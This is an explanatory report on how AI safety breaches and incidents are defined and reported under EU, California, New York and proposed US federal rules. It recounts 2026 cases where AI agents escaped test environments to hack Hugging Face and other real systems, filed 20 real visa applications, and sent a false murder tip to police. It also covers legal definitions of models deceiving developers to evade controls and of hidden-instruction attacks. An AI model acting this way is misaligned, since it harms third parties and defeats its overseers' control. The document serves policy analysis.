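# Reporting AI safety breaches to regulators and industry bodies

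## What is a serious safety breach, and who could receive the report?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish frameworks in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to put safeguards around the models that have them. Sometimes a company breaks such a promise, and outsiders depend largely on the company to find out about it. Older industries with dangerous products have reporting duties for this kind of problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine of these industries in the United States, from nuclear power to pesticides. Airlines, for instance, must report certain accidents to the aviation regulator, and hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies.

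The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, AI developers are now asking for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December, reported that in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for oversight, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law had followed. It remains open whether a developer should have to report a serious breach of its own safety promises, and whether the report should go to a public regulator, an industry body, or both.

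### Breaches, incidents and near misses

A *safety commitment* is a promise about safety that a developer makes in its own published framework, in a code it signs or in an agreement with a government. Breaking a commitment is a *serious breach* if it raises the risk of severe harm or shows that the developer's controls do not work. Publishing a promised test report three days late would break a commitment, but nobody would need to know urgently. The breach would be serious if the company found that the test had never been run, because it would then have reason to doubt its other controls too.

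An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it, whether or not the developer broke a commitment. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

Other writers draw these lines differently, which matters because legal duties depend on them. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for a faulty condition in the system before anything has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in law and in the public databases. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" excludes near misses. California's definition, which New York has adopted,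 covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. Sidhu and colleagues still consider the boundary between a near miss and an incident an open problem.

In 2026, AI agents made what researchers described as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, the Associated Press reported in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Judged by harm, this was a near miss. But if the developer had restricted the agents to other systems, the attempts themselves crossed a boundary, which makes this an incident.

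A breach can occur without any incident. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework prescribed for models with high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that this model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nobody claimed that the model had hurt anyone. The dispute was entirely about how to interpret OpenAI's own framework, and it mattered legally because California's law SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

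An incident can also happen without a broken commitment. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam. This was a mild incident, and nothing in the Associated Press account suggests that a commitment was broken.

A single event can be both a safety incident and a possible breach of a company's own policy. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July, some experts said the models might have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's policy required a temporary pause in development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The hack was an admitted fact, but somebody had to compare the facts with the policy to decide whether OpenAI had also broken it. A reporting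 rule that covers only incidents doesn't make anyone responsible for that comparison.

### An invented case: the missed evaluation

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to run a particular evaluation for dangerous abilities on any powerful new model before staff use it. An engineer then discovers that the company has been using such a model internally for six weeks without running the evaluation. The lapse has harmed no one outside the company, but a rival with similar procedures may have the same gap and not know it.

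This is a breach without an incident. It is hardly even a near miss, since no particular event came close to causing harm; it is closer to what Wei and Heim call a hazard. A reassuring result from a late evaluation would not settle whether the breach is serious, though the developer might treat the matter as closed. The result would be evidence only about the model, and the control would still have failed for six weeks without anyone noticing.

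Critics have made a milder charge of this type against Google. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported that when Google updated Deep Think, it at first pointed to evaluations of an older model, although it had promised in its framework to run new ones after a material increase in performance. Google said the older evaluations applied and that it had also run additional ones.

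Anthropic itself disclosed a closer parallel. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no reviewer could have spotted the problem in the ordinary records. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. It published the episode partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable.

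### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three activities in its title, which discussions of AI safety often treat as one. The Forum is an association of leading developers: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

*Information sharing* is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments to prevent problems. For example, a developer that finds a new way to trick a model past its safeguards tells other developers, which the Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to do since March 2025. *Incident reporting* is when a company notifies a public authority, within a set period, of an event that meets defined criteria. The law usually requires this, and its purpose is oversight. *Incident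 response* is the work of containing and repairing the damage, done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams while the event is still going on.

The Forum argues for keeping sharing among members separate from compulsory reporting, because companies "will rationally limit what they share" if a remark to fellow members can create a duty to report to a regulator. It therefore wants narrow, precise triggers for compulsory reports and voluntary channels for most near misses and early warnings. It also points out that receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them.

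This argument has some merit, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers at Georgetown University have argued for mandatory reporting of near misses as well. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would miss most of what could be learned. But too many reports can make the important ones hard to spot. Wei and Heim find agreement in the literature that a firm should at least not be punished for reporting its own near miss.

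Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A missed evaluation does not clearly belong to any of these categories, and it would not trigger an incident report because it is not an incident. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum also stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A duty to report breaches would therefore need its own trigger and a recipient with a mandate to take such reports.

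### What a recipient can do with a report

Possible recipients range from self-regulating firms to public authorities. Under self-regulation, firms write their own rules and police one another. Under direct regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules. *Co-regulation* lies between the two, with an industry or professional body doing part of the regulating and a public authority backing or supervising it.

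An *industry body* is any organisation of firms that sets or monitors standards for them. A *voluntary association*, like the Forum, is an industry body that firms may join and leave freely and that has no legal power. A *supervised self-regulatory organisation*, or SRO, has compulsory membership and binding rules, which a government agency, its *supervisor*, approves and can override.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) named FINRA, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) that oversees US brokers, as the model. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without a supervisor and compulsory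 membership, it would be a voluntary association rather than an SRO, whatever its rules. Even advocates of self-regulation rarely propose it as a full substitute for law. For example, Live Science's opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* urges private regulation among rival AI firms but still calls government action essential.

A recipient can do four things with a report, and the three kinds of recipient are not equally good at them.

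| Recipient | Investigate | Punish | Warn other firms | Inform the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Can demand records, where the law gives it that power | Fines, orders, court action | Any firm | Yes, within secrecy rules |
| Voluntary association | As far as the member agreed when it joined | Expulsion at most | Its members, and others if it chooses | If its members allow it |
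| SRO | Can demand records from every member | Fines, suspension, exclusion | Its members, which means every firm that has to join | If its rules or its supervisor require it |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because a firm that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Agencies without regulatory power tend to win more trust. Regulators may also prefer not to receive reports if a large number would make their own supervision look poor. Still, compulsory reports to an authority that can act seem to change behaviour. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%.

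Different recipients can also receive different parts of a report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that details of how a developer builds its models should go only to government, while information on risks, harms and safeguards should also go to outside experts and to developers that contribute reports themselves. The information shared with this wider group would include any circumstances in which a developer's internal procedures "were not effective or were not adopted", which describes the missed evaluation almost exactly. In their view, a government recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act.

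### Four routes for a report

**Regulator only.** The developer reports the missed evaluation only to a public agency. The agency can investigate and, if the law allows, impose a penalty. The rival learns that it may have a gap only if the agency understands the report and passes on a warning.

If the developer reports **only to a voluntary association**, the rival could be checking its own records within days, provided it is a member. But no one can force the developer to share more than it wants to, and the public may never hear of the lapse.

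Under **dual reporting**, the developer must send the same report to both the regulator and the industry body. The warning and the investigation can then start at the same time, but the developer knows that a regulator with the power to fine it will read everything it tells its peers. Each recipient may also assume that the other is handling the breach. The duplicate paperwork is easier to fix. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples, takes a single report and routes it to the agencies concerned.

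The developer could report first to a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which must pass the report to its supervisor when stated conditions hold. One condition might be that a lapse lasted more than thirty days, in which case the SRO would have to report the missed evaluation to its supervisor. A vaguer condition, such as "significant risk", would let the SRO decide whether to pass on the report, even though its members are the firms it judges.

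### What any design must settle

Wei and Heim list outcomes, system behaviour and violations of procedure as possible triggers for a report. Only a trigger based on procedure covers the missed evaluation. Companies can evade loosely worded rules. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, companies did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can also reduce their duty to report by promising less.

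*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most serious incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a finished analysis. To avoid this problem, Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice that the company completes later. For a breach, the rule must also define when the deadline starts running. In the invented case, that could be the day the engineer noticed or the day, perhaps weeks later, when the company's lawyers agreed that it was a breach.

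A rival developer that receives the report needs to know which check failed and how. It does not need the model's design, and it may not need the name of the developer whose check failed. The public has a stronger claim than a rival to know that name.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. Users could not report this missed evaluation, because the model was never released. Unless an employee speaks up or an outside auditor has access to the records, only the company has evidence of it.

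A rival developer may not be covered because it is outside the industry association, in another country or below the size at which the law applies. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects that rules such as mandatory audits impose fixed costs that only large firms can absorb. Safety advocates reply that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers would spare them the expense but leave the regulator and the industry body unaware of their breaches.

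## What must AI developers report to governments today?

The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. No US federal law requires this. The existing duties mostly apply after someone has been harmed, so the developer that missed its evaluation in the invented case would probably not have to file an incident report under any of these laws. It might still have broken California's law, which allows the state to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework but does not directly require the developer to reveal the failure.

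### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, its term for the most capable models that can do many different tasks, to report serious incidents. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must track these incidents and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

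An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Mondaq, *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting*, 2025). The link can be indirect, as when a system gives a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor's decision then harms the patient.

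"Without undue delay" can be interpreted in many ways. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. These run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
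| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

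The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Those reports must go to national authorities within two to fifteen days. The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The missed evaluation is not a serious incident under the Act, because it led to no harm, even indirectly. The Code comes closer to covering it, because signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety frameworks and must include any instances in which they did not. A signatory would therefore have to record the missed evaluation, possibly many months later, in a document that the Commission could ask to see. That record is useful to an investigator who already has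 suspicions, but the requirement does not oblige the signatory to alert anyone.

Skipping the evaluation might also break the Act itself, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. In the invented case, only the developer's staff had used the model, so the duty might not apply yet.

### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

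The law requires a report of any *critical safety incident*, which it defines as one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

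A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Three of the four definitions require actual harm, and one of them requires that harm to come from a catastrophe. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer, even if no harm results.

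This leaves out most of what went wrong in 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. It hurt nobody, and nothing in the account suggests that it deceived Anthropic. In the case of the false murder tip, the model gave false information to the Philadelphia police, not to Anthropic. Neither event looks like a critical safety incident under SB 53.

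Californian officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* said that even the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, possibly because the Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anybody is injured.

When California's reporting duty applies, the developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later.

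California's enacted law counts the 15-day deadline from the discovery of an incident, although a State Assembly committee analysis describes it as 15 days "of the incident". The false police tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*. If the law had covered it, the 15 days would have started only after those 72 days. The rule therefore gives a developer with poor monitoring more time after an incident to report it than one that notices problems quickly.

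The Office can pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it does not have to warn other developers. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Another developer with the same faulty procedure might wait a year for any sign of the problem, and even then the summary might be too general to help.

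### Breaking the law without having to say so

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer in the invented case is large enough, it broke the law when it failed to run the evaluation. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, even though the lapse harmed nobody.

But the Attorney General would first have to find out about the missed evaluation, and the law's disclosure duties don't quite cover it. It isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer needn't report it as one. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the most likely to reveal the missed evaluation, because the invented case is about internal use. But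 a developer that never carried out the assessment has nothing to summarise. An official who knew that a new model existed might notice that it was missing from the summaries.

When a large developer releases a model to outsiders, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A missed evaluation could come to light then, but the release might be months away. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish the report.

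The law also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. Once the engineer has reported the lapse, the company could not claim in public that it evaluates every powerful model before staff use it. If it had made the claim earlier and honestly believed it, an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect it. The company can probably satisfy the ban by saying nothing about its compliance.

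SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has violated the law. If the engineer is one of these employees, she could report the missed evaluation under legal protection, although her employer has no duty to report it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law also protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even though the company need not tell the Office of Emergency Services about such a danger.

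Without such an employee, enforcement depends on outsiders comparing a company's published promises with its visible conduct, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders could not have made that comparison for a model that only the company's staff had used.

### New York

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act applies to developers of models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations and uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

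The main differences are in how quickly developers must report and who handles the reports. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a developer will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and must report whenever it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. That wording should make it harder for a company to postpone the deadline while its lawyers decide what the event was. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

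The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Fees from developers will pay for the office. Its staff will be dedicated to AI, whereas the agency California chose mainly handles disasters. The office will be able to write rules and enforce parts of the Act, and Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General will also have enforcement powers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

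New York will require developers to report the same few kinds of event as California, only faster. Since its framework requirements match California's, a large developer that skips a promised evaluation should also be liable to a penalty in New York, but it won't have to report the lapse as an incident. The new office might try to require such reports through its rules, though how far its powers extend is unclear.

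| | European Union | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations |
| What triggers a report | Serious harm; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
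| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
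| Can the authorities punish a harmless breach of the developer's own framework? | Possibly, if it also breaks a duty in the Act | Yes, if the developer is large | Probably, if the developer is large |
| Must the developer report that breach as an incident? | No | No | No |

Both states can accept a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. California's provision, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then breaks Californian law if it fails to meet it, so federal guidance that isn't legally binding on its own could become binding on that developer.

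### The missing federal law

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They say the relevant bills are stalled in Congress.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours about the most serious reports.

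Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill with a much broader list of reportable matters than California's. The list includes a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, the theft of model weights, and capabilities that could help attackers disable critical infrastructure, even if nobody has been hurt. But most of the list concerns what a developer has found out about its model, so a developer that skipped its evaluation might have nothing to report. The bill would need to separately require developers to report tests they promised but did not run.

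The other bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), introduced on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that it would require companies that train frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the draft included incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

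The draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California's law makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. If Congress replaced that law with a duty to write a plan, without an equally clear duty to follow it, a harmless breach like the missed evaluation would no longer be punishable.

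In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of the package could be ready for a House vote in December. By early December, Congress had not passed a law.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The executive branch has told companies to report anyway. President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, using his administration's official term for AI, "super intelligence". When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip a few days later, the task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a critical national security duty that was not optional, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,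 2026) reports that the task force's leaders also said late notification "will not be tolerated".

There is little sign that the demand is a legal order, though it sounds like one. The task force is not a regulator, as Lee and Hedlin note, and its statement set out no penalties for late reports. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). This suggests that companies do not already have a legal duty to report.

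A developer may still find the demand hard to ignore, since these officials will advise the president on how to regulate developers. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says that period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. One of its vice-chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing a system for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks" and similar problems, in Stan's summary. "Breach" here seems to mean a security failure and would not obviously include a broken promise.

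The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September adds no reporting duty either. The signatories agreed to identify and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin found no requirement or deadline for notifying a regulator. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies face no penalty for breaking the accord.

### The federal practices of 16 October

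The most detailed federal text on AI incident reporting is also voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The practices introduce two definitions, which the National Law Review sets out.

A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

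These definitions do not require harm, and Hoefer points out that they apply whether or not anyone outside the developer was affected. The visa applications fit them well because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment but acted on a live government site. In California, the same event would probably go unreported. Companies in the US must therefore follow narrow definitions but can choose whether to use a broad one.

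The last three of the ten practices cover reporting. A company should first notify the organisations whose systems its agents compromised, including those the agents only passed through to reach another target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. It should then make any reports that existing law requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, the company should inform the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

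The missed evaluation fits neither definition, because no agent misbehaved and no particular event came close to becoming a control incident.

The definition of a control incident also excludes some failures that do involve agents. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This keeps the category focused on agents that depart from their task on their own, which helps researchers studying that problem. But if the developer promised to protect its agent against hidden instructions, the attack could reveal a broken commitment. A TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is reasonable because an organisation whose system an agent has damaged will want a report whether or not an attacker was involved.

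The agencies have not yet turned the practices into a reporting protocol, so companies have no required form or deadline. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the road map for further work on AI incidents that NIST published in early November. It includes updating the agency's main incident-response guide and examining what AI-specific reporting would need.

The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, they could affect companies long before Congress acts. But courts and insurers usually look at a company's conduct after something has gone wrong, which does little to reveal breaches that caused no harm.

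### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, examined the state and EU rules in September, a month before the federal practices appeared. In its brief, Zaheed Kara notes that people learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, from companies that AI agents had broken into, from government evaluators and from developers that chose to publish. Because several jurisdictions already required reporting, Kara takes this as a sign that the rules have important gaps.

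His evidence supports that view, but California keeps incident reports out of its public records, so the authorities may know of cases that the public does not. The state's first annual summary should give some idea of how many reports arrived. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence because the officials themselves said that it did not qualify.

GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near misses and to cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as after release. The second change would matter a great deal in the EU, because the AI Act focuses on models on the market. California's definition of a critical safety incident already includes internal use, so the problem there is the high threshold for harm.

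Near misses are harder to write into law. The Frontier Model Forum's objection to vague triggers has some merit here. A phrase such as "reasonably foreseeable risk" can work in voluntary guidance. If a law enforced it with fines, cautious companies might report every odd action by an agent, while others would interpret the phrase so narrowly that they reported almost nothing. Legislators could reduce the problem by listing particular events, such as an agent reaching a live system from a test environment, but they would have to update the list often.

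Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU rules do not require such investigations or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. Outside investigations followed the Hugging Face attack, but they were voluntary and limited in scope, and Kara argues that they left important questions open.

Investigators need evidence, so GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. Anthropic, for example, had no ordinary logs of its contractors' unfiltered chats. GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. The operator of a website that receives a strange request may not know that an AI agent sent it, let alone which company was running the agent. PYMNTS reported that some organisations targeted by AI models in the summer never noticed. Under GovAI's proposals,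 developers would have to plan how to fix the failure after an investigation, someone would check that they had done it, and other companies would learn what went wrong. The brief also proposes trying out safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly.

With these changes, regulators would hear about events like the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack. They might still not hear about the missed evaluation, because GovAI's expanded duty covers incidents and near misses, and a lapse in procedure may be neither. An independent investigator could discover the lapse while looking into something else. If the untested model later broke into another company's systems, for example, the investigator would presumably ask which evaluations the developer had run and find that one was missing, but by then the lapse would no longer be harmless.

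## What have AI developers reported without being required to?

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from accounts that no law required. Developers, victims, government testers and outside researchers wrote them. The accounts contain enough detail to work out how long several of the incidents stayed hidden and who noticed them first. They contain much less about broken safety commitments, because they mostly describe what a model did.

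### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face was the first to reveal the attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents were using.

OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were misbehaving during a test of hacking skills. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had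 found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same attack separately.

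OpenAI also had to add to its first report a week later, when it disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other evaluations. If a rule had required a complete report at the outset, Hugging Face might have waited longer to learn whose agents they were, which was the fact it most needed.

Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, models that should have been attacking invented targets broke into the real systems of three organisations. The test environments had internet access by mistake, after a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic run such tests. In the worst case, a model reached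 a database and several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than OpenAI's that developers will report voluntarily. Hugging Face was already investigating and had traces that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have expected to avoid being identified for long. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know anything had happened. But Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, when such tests were already in the news and a later discovery by someone else would have looked much worse than disclosure.

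Anthropic then widened its search to tests in which models were allowed to use the internet. On 9 October it reported finding nothing else as serious as the three break-ins, but it described milder cases, including the 20 visa applications and the false murder tip. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says Anthropic did not name the organisations involved because some of them asked it not to. The State Department and the Philadelphia police supplied the details themselves.

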